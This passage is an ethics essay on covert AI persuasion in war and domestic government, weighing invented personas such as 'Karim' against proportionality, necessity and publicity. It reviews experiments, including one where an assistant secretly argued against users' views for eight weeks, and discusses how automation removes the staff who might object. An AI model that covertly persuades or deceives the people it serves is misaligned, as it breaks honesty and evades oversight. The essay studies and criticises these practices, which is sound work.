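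Larger tests have found much smaller gains from tailoring. In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, some of which used participants' own explanations of their views, and gained less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, calls the evidence on tailoring mixed, with gains of about three points in some studies and little or none in others. Choosing the right argument may matter more when a system has room for only one, as in the study by Salvi and colleagues, who told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate.

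If tailoring adds half a point, that gain is a weak justification for an army to read the posts of 100,000 people. But these experiments mostly tested whether a model can use someone's background and stated opinions to pick better arguments about public policy. They did not test whether a message about kidnapped boys works better on an anxious father late at night. Such a test would be hard to justify ethically, so evidence on the most troubling kind of tailoring may remain scarce.

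### From opinions to actions

Commanders judge an operation by what people do, so evidence about behaviour is more useful to them than survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after a conversation of about seven minutes. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

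The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing the least of eight strategies, by 16 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 24. The researchers could easily have missed a modest link between attitudes and actions, since they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, but an army clearly should not use changes in attitudes to measure changes in actions, or the reverse.

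The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who already did. In the village, the closest match to those existing supporters is people who dislike the insurgents but keep quiet about it. They may be the easiest to push into acting, and they would face the reprisals.

Donations showed a similar result in the study of expert persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked with canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Signing a petition and donating pennies are real acts, but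 people give up little by doing them, while a shopkeeper who refuses armed men could lose his shop.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use an AI assistant that the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

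- For eight weeks, a stealth group used an assistant that argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.
- A control group used the assistant without that instruction.
- A third group also used the ordinary assistant, but then had one plainly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

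The single open conversation raised support for the side it argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to +3.7 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, the effect of hidden persuasion was just large enough to distinguish from zero, and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The hidden effect was smaller partly because many people never saw the message. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The hidden mentions were brief, typically 54 words in a conversation about something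 else, compared with 212 words on basic income in the open one. Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, because people answered the survey straight after it. Among those whose conversations offered an opening to raise the topic within a day of the survey, the hidden effect was larger, but still under a third of the open one.

Concealment by itself was probably not the main obstacle, because a hidden slant can change opinions when the person is already discussing the relevant subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Opinions shifted about half as much as in the open conversation on basic income, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

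Karim would have this advantage, since a neighbour can bring up the insurgents whenever he likes. But the experiment concealed an assistant's purpose and did not invent a person, so it cannot show how effective an invented neighbour would be. The open conversation is an equally poor guide to the effect of a message signed by the army, since participants were talking to a survey chatbot and had no soldiers in their district. Still, given this result, the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes that hidden persuasion is more effective, which matters for judging whether concealment is necessary.

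A small average effect can also involve many people. In a district of 100,000 adults, one percentage point is 1,000 people. If the message encouraged them to defy insurgents, its failure to persuade the other 99,000 would not make those 1,000 any safer.

The main results, with their comparison groups, are these:

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Immediate result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
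| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policy opinions | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | About 9 points on a 100-point scale | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), policy opinions | 4,055 | Non-political chat | About 14 points, 4 to 8 more than human persuaders | About 2 points after 5–10 months |
| The same study, donations | 2,888 | Non-political chat | 21p more of a £1 bonus, 15p more than canvassers | None detectable after 4.5 months |
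| Hackenburg and colleagues (April 2026), petitions | 14,779 | Non-political chat | 13 and 20 percentage points more signatures | – |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 1,406 | Non-political chat | 21 percentage points more support | – |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | 2,566 | Ordinary assistant | 1 percentage point after eight weeks | – |

### Propaganda outside the laboratory

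Even early language models could write persuasive propaganda. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021 about the main claims of six articles from real covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim. Agreement rose to 47.4 per cent among those who read the original article and 43.5 per cent among those who read a version by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. It reached 52.7 per cent when a person improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of three versions. Readers answered immediately after reading, so these figures probably overstate any lasting change.

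Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. It copied other sites' articles almost word for word until September 2023, when its operators began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before the change. The researchers showed 880 US adults articles about Ukraine from before and after the change, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible the site seemed. Other changes at the site around the same time may also have affected these results.

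Producing more material does not necessarily mean reaching more people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies investigating influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people widely shared the material. Only about 1 per cent of the content that social media users or platforms had flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. Both findings predate most of 2026 and are incomplete, since a company cannot see what an army does with a model on its own computers, and misleading posts go unflagged if nobody recognises them. But they fit the review's point that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it.

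Reaching a large audience does not prove that a campaign influenced it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's human-run campaign around the 2016 US election employed 400 people and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what that campaign achieved.

### Survey participants and civilians in a war

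In early 2026, the Safety Report concluded that AI persuades at least as well as non-experts in experiments, but that evidence of its real-world effects remains limited. The comparison with expert humans has since strengthened the case that AI is persuasive in experiments. The eight-week trial provides rare field evidence, and it suggests that laboratory figures can greatly overstate how much AI persuades people who are free to talk about something else.

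War could make these effects weaker or stronger. The insurgents would answer the army's messages, and competing arguments usually weaken each other. People who risk their lives by acting on a claim also have more reason to doubt it than participants moving a slider in an experiment. But someone who needs to know which road is safe may seek out messages that a voter in peacetime would ignore. Researchers recruited nearly all the people in these experiments in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, so the results give little guidance on which influence would be stronger. Opinion would also be harder to measure in a war, because frightened people may give whatever survey answers they think are safe.

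He would also know that the army was not impartial. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, even though it was defending economists' consensus. People would suspect an army's signed messages of bias much more strongly, which is one reason officers might prefer Karim.

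The experiments provide the least evidence about lost trust. Researchers who measured trust mostly asked about the messenger. Goldstein and colleagues asked whether an article seemed trustworthy, and Velez and colleagues asked whether people trusted the assistant. After eight weeks, the stealth group trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did, but found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Nobody asked whether participants had become warier of other sources. To measure how Karim affects trust in a village, researchers would have to ask people whether they still believed their neighbours, the clinic and the local news, and ask again after people learned of the deception.

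## How can harm to belief and trust be weighed against a purpose?

To judge whether Karim is proportionate, an officer has to compare the good the operation will probably do with everything it will probably damage. Planners of an air strike count deaths, injuries and ruined buildings. In his paper on cognitive warfare, Miller distinguishes four kinds of harm:

- harm to people, whether physical or psychological
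- damage to objects, such as buildings and computers, and to the natural environment that supports human life
- damage to software and data, which he calls "soft damage"
- damage to institutions, which includes eroding the trust they depend on

A single lie can cause all four. Suppose the army's system tells shopkeepers that the local clinic works for the insurgents. They believe it, though it is false, and one of them sets fire to the clinic. The fire destroys the patients' records, and families stay away long after the building reopens. Planners also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. If parents lose trust in the clinic and their children fall ill as a result, the illness is much of the reason the lost trust is bad.

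Persuading ten thousand villagers to think worse of the insurgents brings a benefit only if some of them then act differently, and changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. If Hurka is right about which goods count, what they do must also serve the just cause. Fewer murders of schoolteachers would count as a benefit, but not a better reputation for the army's generals.

Losing trust is not always harmful. Skerker thinks it is good if people lose confidence in a deceitful totalitarian government. Trust is worth protecting when the institution deserves it, as a clinic that treats everyone does.

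Miller weighs the wrongness of the method as well as the harm it does. Deceiving the shopkeeper would therefore count against Karim even if it never harmed the shopkeeper.

### Secondary effects

A message's side effects may be worse than its intended effects. Skerker points out that the reverse is usually true of weapons, whose intended effects are death and injury. A planted story might achieve only a minister's resignation, yet leave readers distrusting every newspaper that printed it. *Disinformation and Epidemics* describes a Russian campaign that aimed to disrupt American elections and cause unrest, but also significantly affected public health in the United States.

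Secondary effects are also hard to predict. Military planners know the blast radius of a bomb and can roughly estimate how blockading a harbour will affect an economy. Skerker contrasts these cases with *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a supposed Jewish plot to control the world, which he says the tsarist secret police created in 1903. Jihadists and neo-Nazis still cite it to justify violence against Jews, more than a century after the tsarist state collapsed.

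The *Protocols* are unusual, since most propaganda is soon forgotten. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice*, a 2022 study of covert pro-Western accounts, found that the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. But a rare message can still do harm for generations, and an estimate of expected harm has to include that possibility. Even if planners cannot predict which message will last, they can identify dangerous subjects, just as the forgers of 1903 could have foreseen that their work would endanger Jews. Lies about minorities, epidemics or food safety can lead people to attack the innocent or fail to protect themselves.

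Skerker wants officers to ask whether a message's secondary effects are proportionate to its purpose, even when the message is true. He thinks they would need considerable help from analysts to answer this, and that they should not run operations in unfamiliar situations without that help. He also worries that nobody will record the effects afterwards, which would make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for them.

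### An illustrative sum

In a hypothetical example, an army's covert campaign reaches a million people and changes 10,000 minds in a way that helps a just cause. The campaign has a probability *p* of being exposed. If it were exposed, 30,000 people would lose their trust in the health service, perhaps because one of the neighbours the campaign invented was a nurse.

If one person's changed mind and one person's lost trust count equally, the expected balance is 10,000 − 30,000*p*, which turns negative once *p*, the probability of exposure, exceeds 1/3. If lost trust counts three times as much, the balance is 10,000 − 90,000*p*, which turns negative above 1/9. If the changed minds last a month and the lost trust lasts a year, each loss should arguably be weighted by a further factor of 12.

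| How lost trust compares with a changed mind | The balance turns negative above |
|---|---|
| Counts equally | 1/3 (33%) |
| Counts three times as much | 1/9 (11%) |
| Counts equally but lasts 12 times as long | 1/36 (3%) |
| Counts three times as much and lasts 12 times as long | 1/108 (1%) |

An officer who thought the risk of exposure was 5 per cent could therefore approve or reject the same campaign, depending on which row he chose. He would also have little evidence for that figure. Outsiders know only about the covert campaigns that have been exposed, so they cannot work out what share stays secret. The risk also grows with time. A 5 per cent chance of exposure each year amounts to about 40 per cent over ten years, which is too high for every row of the table.

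The figure of 30,000 is just as uncertain, although there is evidence that such losses can be large. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover to hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates that vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with high support for Islamist groups, relative to districts with low support. The CIA was spying rather than persuading, so these percentages cannot be applied to an invented nurse. But the paper also concludes that groups with a motive to spread mistrust can magnify the damage. An army usually runs influence operations where it has enemies, so it should expect some group there to spread mistrust.

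Even after an operation has ended, its effects may be impossible to measure. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the US military secretly disparaged Chinese vaccines in the Philippines from 2020. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. *Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines*, an online survey from January 2021, found that 85 per cent of respondents lacked confidence in a Chinese vaccine. But many Filipinos already distrusted China, and a scare over a dengue vaccine had damaged confidence in vaccines generally, so the survey cannot show how much the American posts contributed to the lack of confidence.

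### Why better data would not settle it

Even if the army knew all these figures, it would have no common unit for comparing a false belief, lost trust and a saved life. Ordinary proportionality has a similar problem, because commanders have to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, but they can at least count the deaths. One solution is to measure lost trust by its results. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* recounts that vaccination rates plummeted after the Philippine dengue scare, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. One can count missed vaccinations and measles cases, but this measure leaves out whatever is wrong with deceiving people who come to no further harm, which is the shopkeeper's main complaint about Karim.

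Planners may also give too much weight to what is easiest to see. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, which studies defences against hostile campaigns. A hostile campaign does mostly indirect damage across a whole society, whereas defensive measures such as deleting posts or banning users directly harm identifiable people. They conclude that the two are difficult to balance, but don't regard this as a reason to do nothing. An army running its own campaign would probably make the opposite mistake and underestimate the harm it does, because it can see the shopkeepers who have stopped supplying insurgents but not the mistrust spreading through the next district.

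The illustrative sum also leaves out most of the million people the campaign reached. If the messages came from invented neighbours, the army deceived many people whose minds it did not change. Suppose it deceived all one million, and each deception counts one-hundredth as much as a changed mind. Together the deceptions count as much as 10,000 changed minds, which cancels the whole benefit even if nobody exposes the campaign.

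Some people think that no number of trivial complaints adds up to a serious one, just as no number of mild headaches would justify letting someone die. That is plausible when the harms remain separate, as when a million people each briefly believe in a neighbour who does not exist, but less plausible when small harms damage something people share. One parent's doubts hardly affect a vaccination programme, but the doubts of many parents can cause an outbreak. Miller seems to accept some kind of adding up, since he thinks psychological and institutional harm could pass a threshold that justifies economic sanctions or even war.

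Whatever the right view, an army should not be able to avoid the problem by dividing a campaign into small parts. If a hundred sets of messages each made 300 different people lose trust in the clinic, an officer who reviewed them one at a time might approve them all, even though 30,000 people would lose trust in total. Somebody has to judge the campaign as a whole, including what other units and allies are telling the same people.

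The harm can also outlast the conflict. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that lies have passed from one generation to the next and ended in war. Trust can recover, as confidence in vaccines in the Philippines seemed to be doing by 2020, about three years after the dengue scare. But the army cannot simply end the deception when the war ends. Revealing that Karim never existed would cause the loss of trust that the army had hoped to avoid, while saying nothing would leave the shopkeeper relying on false evidence about his neighbours. Planners should count one of these harms from the start, even if nobody else ever exposes the operation.

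Other states may also copy the practice. Reuters reported that the American campaign in the Philippines was a response to Chinese disinformation about the origin of Covid-19, and *Unheard Voice* found that the covert pro-Western accounts used tactics already familiar from other operations. It is hard to say how much copying any one operation causes, because some governments would deceive foreigners anyway. The officer would do better to ask whether he could accept a rule that allowed every government to do the same whenever it felt as sure of its cause as he does of his. That rule would permit many such operations, because nearly all governments feel sure of their causes.

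### When open persuasion would do

An officer can sometimes use necessity to decide a case that proportionality leaves open, because he or she may be able to rank two methods without putting an exact value on either. Miller's version of the principle rules out a harmful technique if another is as effective but less harmful, or almost as effective but much less harmful. If a signed message would work as well as Karim, using Karim fails this test, however small the risk of exposure.

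This test can be much stricter than proportionality alone. In the illustrative case, suppose an open campaign would change 9,000 minds instead of 10,000 and would not damage trust in the health service. If losing one person's trust counts the same as changing one mind, the covert campaign's balance is 10,000 − 30,000*p*, where *p* is the risk of exposure, so the open campaign is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/30. An officer who looked only at proportionality would accept a risk of up to 1/3, which is ten times as high.

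There is some evidence that secrecy often gains little. In the eight-week experiment with a stealth chatbot, hidden persuasion had far less effect than one open conversation. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data for *Unheard Voice* openly declared a connection to the US military, so they found an audience without inventing local personas. However, followers and likes do not measure persuasion, and the open accounts may have attracted people who already agreed with them.

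An army can also reach an audience through paid advertising instead of invented people. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examined seven news-style websites linked to the Pentagon, whose main accounts on X had drawn more than 67 million views, apparently through paid advertising. The sites published mostly verifiable facts, selected and framed to make a case. But they were only partly open about their sponsor. The disclosure on at least two of them mentioned US government funding without naming the military, and only one of the users whose replies she examined correctly identified the source of the money. Advertising therefore does not make a sponsor open unless readers can easily tell who it is.

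Open persuasion can fail because a government blocks it, as East Germany's did, or because people distrust the sponsor so much that they ignore anything it signs. Necessity may permit secrecy in such cases, but it requires the army to consider alternatives to messages. A senior officer involved in the Philippine campaign told Reuters that the United States had not done a good job of sharing vaccines, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". Sending vaccines was also an alternative, even if the officer did not have the authority to choose it.

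### Is persuasion better because it replaces killing?

Some soldiers find this scrutiny excessive because words are much less harmful than weapons. Small Wars Journal's *The Ethical Imperative of Information* (2025) argues that information warfare "certainly meets the criteria of Proportionality" because it directly causes little or no death or destruction. It also argues that states should exhaust persuasion before they fight, since just war theory makes war a last resort.

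The argument works well when persuasion actually replaces killing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States sent emails through the Iraqi defence ministry's own network, urging officers to give up. Neilsen cites an account by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake in which many units left their tanks neatly parked outside their bases and commanders sent their men home. The sender's identity was not obvious, but the threat of invasion was real, the recipients were soldiers, and many of them would otherwise have been killed.

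The army was never going to shoot the shopkeeper, so for him the alternative to Karim is an honest message or none at all. If Karim shortens the war, the people saved may be soldiers or civilians elsewhere, while the shopkeeper is deceived and put at risk of reprisal. The lives saved should count in the operation's favor, but the army has to show that it would probably save some. As Devidal warned, such operations may simply add to the usual violence.

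The essay's "certainly" also depends on counting only direct effects. It later concedes that information can directly cause psychological harm and indirectly cause physical damage, and recommends that planners use war games to test for these effects. It accepts deceiving enemy forces but condemns misinformation that denies civilians what it calls a fundamental human right to the truth. By the essay's own standards, then, its argument supports honest persuasion of civilians but is little help in Karim's case.

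The low cost of persuasion can also make the argument misleading. Skerker notes that influence operations attract policymakers because they cost less than military ones, are easier to hide and do not directly threaten anyone's life. A government that would never have bombed a town might readily deceive its inhabitants, and in that case it is using persuasion where there would otherwise have been peace, not killing.

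### Deception to stop an atrocity

A complete ban on deception would be hardest to defend when a lie could prevent a massacre. Neilsen imagines a state whose hackers discover that a hostile regime is building an extermination camp. They could publish the plans, but then the regime would find and close the breach. Instead they secretly alter the blueprints, cancel deliveries and send officials slightly wrong orders, which delays the killing.

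Neilsen holds that such operations are permissible, and sometimes required, once honest efforts such as diplomacy and public condemnation no longer seem likely to succeed on their own. She sets five conditions:

1. The operation seems likely to prevent violence, without demanding heroic sacrifices from the spies or the state they serve.
2. It affects only the right people.
3. It does less harm than severe sanctions or armed intervention.
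4. It does not impersonate the head of state.
5. It can at least buy time for a rescue or for the perpetrators to reconsider.

The operation could still go wrong. If the perpetrators discovered the deception, they might speed up the killing. Allied spies might mistake the false plans for real ones. Altering the place and time of a planned execution would be disastrous if rescuers were relying on that information. These risks are a reason for care, but a rule that forbade the hackers to change a delivery date would be very hard to justify to the people about to be killed.

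Some deceptions save lives by moving the danger elsewhere. In 1944 the double agent Eddie Chapman, working for Britain, sent the Germans false reports of where their rockets were landing in London, so that they would aim at less populated areas. Neilsen says this reduced civilian deaths. But people in those areas faced more danger without having agreed to it. Most of us would probably accept this, since the rockets were going to fall somewhere.

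None of this justifies Karim, since Neilsen's hackers deceive people who are probably complicit. Neilsen leaves open whether a state may spread disinformation on social media for the same purpose. In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), Fabre goes further and argues that, under certain conditions, a state may subvert a foreign election to prevent or end large-scale human rights violations, even by spreading disinformation about candidates. This is harder to accept, because the lie deceives voters who have done nothing wrong and damages their own means of removing a murderous government. The lie also saves lives only if it changes the result and the new government behaves better.

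An exception for atrocities is also easy to abuse, as Russia showed when it justified invading Ukraine with false claims of genocide. A defensible exception would require evidence of a particular planned or continuing atrocity, and approval from someone outside the unit that wanted to lie. It might cover deceiving civilians to save them, for example with a false flood warning that empties a village before a militia arrives. The villagers would almost certainly endorse that lie once they knew the reason. But they might ignore the next flood warning, so even this lie would be justified only if the truth could not get them out in time.

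### What AI changes in the weighing

An AI system may send messages that nobody has read, which makes their harm hard to forecast. Under the proposal in the Small Wars Journal essay, human officials would check every AI-written message before publication. Checking a million conversations at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 17 people, and would delay every reply.

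Reading a sample is more practical. Suppose the system tells a dangerous lie, such as a false claim about the clinic, in one conversation out of every 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would have about a 95 per cent chance of including the lie at least once, and would take 1,000 hours to read. But about 100 people would have heard the lie by the end of the million conversations. Sampling therefore has to begin early, and the reviewers need to know enough about the village to recognise what is dangerous there. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that giving a human the final say does not guarantee control, because people too easily accept a machine's advice.

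AI also has some advantages over leaflets and broadcasts. The system can keep a complete record of what it told people, which would partly address Skerker's worry that nobody records the effects. Operators can begin with a few hundred people, pause to check the results, and switch off every conversation at once if something goes wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe how hostile campaigns monitor their effects on three levels: reactions to single posts, shifts in public belief, and large events such as protests. An army could use the same levels to look for harm. For example, it might count clinic visits and decide beforehand how large a fall would make it end the campaign.

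Monitoring can show that a message is frightening people away from the clinic, but it cannot measure the mistrust that would follow if a covert campaign were exposed, because until then people do not know there is anything to distrust. In the illustrative calculation, all 30,000 losses occur after exposure. A covert campaign could therefore pass every check for months and still prove disproportionate, and switching off the system at that point would not restore trust.

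## May a government use AI persuasion on its own public?

By Cibralic's reasoning, Karim would be no better if the shopkeeper's own government had invented him, and many people would say he would be worse. Unlike an army, which can eventually go home if it loses a village's trust, a government that deceives its own public has to go on taxing and policing them and asking for their votes.

### Consent to what is hidden

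Liberal states force people to obey the law and justify this by the consent of the governed. Skerker argues that citizens cannot consent to what their government does unless it is candid with them, so a liberal government's deceptions are presumptively wrong. Deception also helps officials hide crimes, corruption and incompetence from the people who could remove them.

Covert persuasion damages consent more than most secrets do, because it interferes with voters' judgement itself, whereas hiding a spy satellite, for example, withholds one fact by which they might judge the government. If a government fills a town's message boards with invented supporters of a curfew and the town then backs the curfew, the government can hardly cite that support as consent.

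Elections let people dismiss a government, and they can't use that power well if the government has secretly shaped what they think of it. This argument holds even if, as critics have long objected, almost nobody has ever consented to being governed. In 1748 David Hume compared the supposed consent of people who stay in their country to that of a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

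However, the argument applies only to states that claim to rule by consent. A dictator's subjects have given no consent for deception to undermine, yet they surely have no less reason to complain of being deceived. Their complaint must rest on everyone's right to be dealt with honestly. Citizens of a liberal state have a further complaint, because deception also undermines their consent.

### The publicity principle

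Citizens might reasonably agree to some secrets, such as the identity of an undercover police officer. Skerker uses the publicity principle to decide which ones, citing David Luban. The idea goes back to Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. In Skerker's version, a government may use deception to conceal a just covert operation, diplomacy or espionage if it could publicly justify both the secrecy and the deception, so a good reason for keeping something secret does not automatically justify lying about it.

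Officials who only have to imagine a public defence will probably imagine a successful one. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, whom Skerker also cites, wanted citizens or their representatives to actually debate which kinds of secret a government may keep, even if they never learn the secrets themselves. Skerker's third source, Christopher Kutz, writes about secret law, where the problem is worst because people cannot contest rules they have never seen.

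A government that defends deceiving its public has to describe the policy in enough detail for people to see what might be done to them. Almost anyone would accept that governments must sometimes deceive people to keep them safe, but far fewer would accept a policy of using invented neighbours to win support for a curfew.

Unmarked police cars pass this test because a parliament can debate them without publishing the number plates, and the cars work at least as well once drivers know about them. But if a government announced that some of the people in local forums did not exist, residents would start to doubt the real ones. It could keep an invented neighbour like Karim effective only by hiding the whole policy, which Thompson's version forbids.

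### Abroad but not at home

US law bars most covert influence on Americans but allows much of it abroad, and other countries make similar distinctions. Seldon notes in *Canada’s Electronic Spy Agency Used Cyber Operations* that the agency's active cyber operations need the approval of two ministers and may not target Canadians or anyone in Canada.

One argument for this asymmetry is that a state has special duties to its citizens. Skerker points out that there is no just world government, so each state has to protect its own inhabitants in a dangerous world. But he also holds that people have a duty to respect everyone's rights, whatever their nationality. The two views are compatible. A doctor owes her patients a full account of their test results. She doesn't owe strangers the same, but she still may not lie to them about their health. Similarly, a government owes its own citizens an explanation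 of its policies that it doesn't owe the shopkeeper, but it still may not deceive him.

A better argument is that deceiving voters can take away their means of correcting the government, whereas deceiving foreigners does not usually keep a government in office. This is a good reason for a particularly strict ban at home, but not for looser rules abroad, where the people deceived have no vote and usually no court or newspaper that can hold the deceiver to account.

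Power also explains why the Canadian rule protects a foreign tourist in Ottawa, who has not consented to Canada's government but is subject to its police. The shopkeeper likewise has a stronger claim to candour if the army takes control of his town. Its soldiers can then search his shop and arrest him, so the army is governing him and owes him some of the candour that governments owe their own people.

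In practice, messages cross borders. Omand (2021), in *Implementing the UK Integrated Review*, lists three audiences for any British information campaign: the people it is aimed at, the rest of the world, and the British public, whom it must not "inadvertently mislead". He wants planners to take special care when a covert operation meant for foreigners might affect people at home. This standard is stricter than the American ban, which covers only intended influence.

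Omand's preferred model is the Information Research Department, a Cold War unit of the British Foreign Office that helped publicise Soviet dissidents' writings about the Gulag. The unit hid its role but the content was true, so British readers were not given false stories about the Gulag, though they could still misjudge who had chosen the stories and why. To meet Omand's concern completely, an operation would have to use material that the government could let its own citizens read with its name attached, and the government would then seldom need to hide its name from foreigners.

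### Canada in the pandemic

The Canadian military's Covid-19 campaign had about as good a purpose as domestic persuasion can have. WSWS (2021), a socialist news site, dates its launch to 8 April 2020, two weeks after the armed forces announced the deployment of 24,000 personnel to help with the pandemic. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, the plan called for "shaping" and "exploiting" information to prevent civil disobedience and reinforce public health messages. The forces had already acknowledged that their doctrine for such operations was aimed at adversaries and had limited application at home.

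The commanders responsible believed they did not need approval from above. *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* reports that General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, shut the operation down after several advisers questioned its legality and ethics. He gave the order verbally, and some activities continued for another six months until he put it in writing. Vance also asked a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, to find out how the operation had happened. VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy Op Report* quotes Gosselin's description of a mindset that "permeated the thinking at many levels" of the command.

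Intelligence officers separately collected social media data in Ontario, including information on peaceful Black Lives Matter gatherings and their leaders. They said the military needed the data for its work in care homes. The organisers replied that they had held no gatherings outside care homes. *Investigations Conclude*, a researcher's post to an academic mailing list, counts four official investigations into the military's conduct. *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence* reports that in June 2021 the department's leaders declared its wider strategic communications initiative "incompatible" with government communications policy and admitted they had given too little direction.

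The campaign might have passed a test of proportionality alone, since slowing a deadly epidemic is a great good and nobody has shown that the messages did serious harm. It does much worse under the publicity principle, because its planners had not defended it even to the cabinet, let alone to the public. It also fails Omand's principle of right authority, which requires higher-level approval for riskier operations. Omand adds a practical reason for this requirement, which is that secrets no longer stay secret for long. Gosselin's report, for example, came out through an access-to-information request.

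The campaign ended because people inside the organisation saw the plan and objected. An AI system that wrote and delivered the messages would need fewer staff, so fewer people could object. A government that automates persuasion therefore has to build in a safeguard to replace the one that staff happened to provide.

Data collection remains a problem. Bronskill (2026), in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*, reports that Canada's intelligence review agency found that the military could legally gather publicly available information online, but criticised the military's privacy protection and oversight. Even public posts may raise privacy concerns when a government collects and analyses them.

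### Ethiopia's media army

The Canadian campaign broke the government's own rules, but in Ethiopia such work is part of how the government operates. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) draws on research describing a government-organised "media army", paid activists and influencers, and coordinated messaging. These methods supplement censorship and internet shutdowns, and are meant to crowd out rival accounts and keep public debate on subjects the government has chosen. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia government weaponizing digital tools to silence critics* reports critics' allegations that this network works in every region and language. The practice predates the present government. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* cites reports that the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which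 dominated the previous ruling coalition, paid commentators who appeared independent.

During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the Ethiopian government and its supporters used Twitter to address both Ethiopians and foreigners. They presented the TPLF as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial interference. Many participants were sincere supporters, some of them living abroad. The campaign is hard to classify because readers cannot tell sincere supporters from paid participants, and paying a few people casts doubt on the rest.

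Some of the messages used the label of fact-checking to seem authoritative. In November 2020 an account called SOEFactCheck claimed that TPLF operatives had infiltrated refugees fleeing to Sudan in order to spread disinformation. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed retweeted the claim. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, warned that it could discredit the refugees' eyewitness accounts, one of the last reliable sources on the war.

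AI has since made such material cheaper to produce. The Standard reports that in July 2024 government supporters circulated a video in which an apparently AI-generated voice falsely said that Human Rights Watch wanted the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, classed as a terrorist organisation. AI-made images, video and music have also promoted Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea. Former officials and pro-government accounts shared some of this, which does not prove that the government commissioned it. People need honest information most when their government may be asking them to fight, and Global Voices' *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions* (2025) quotes Abiy as reportedly telling business leaders that "we will use force" if peaceful means fail.

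Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous networks of AI personas are running influence operations at scale anywhere. They expect Ethiopia to use AI alongside the people it already employs, who are better at the local languages than the models are. Reach is also limited, because in 2025 only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. But those who are online include journalists, civil servants and politicians, who may mistake manufactured agreement for national opinion. A government could mislead itself this way and become unable to find out what its people think.

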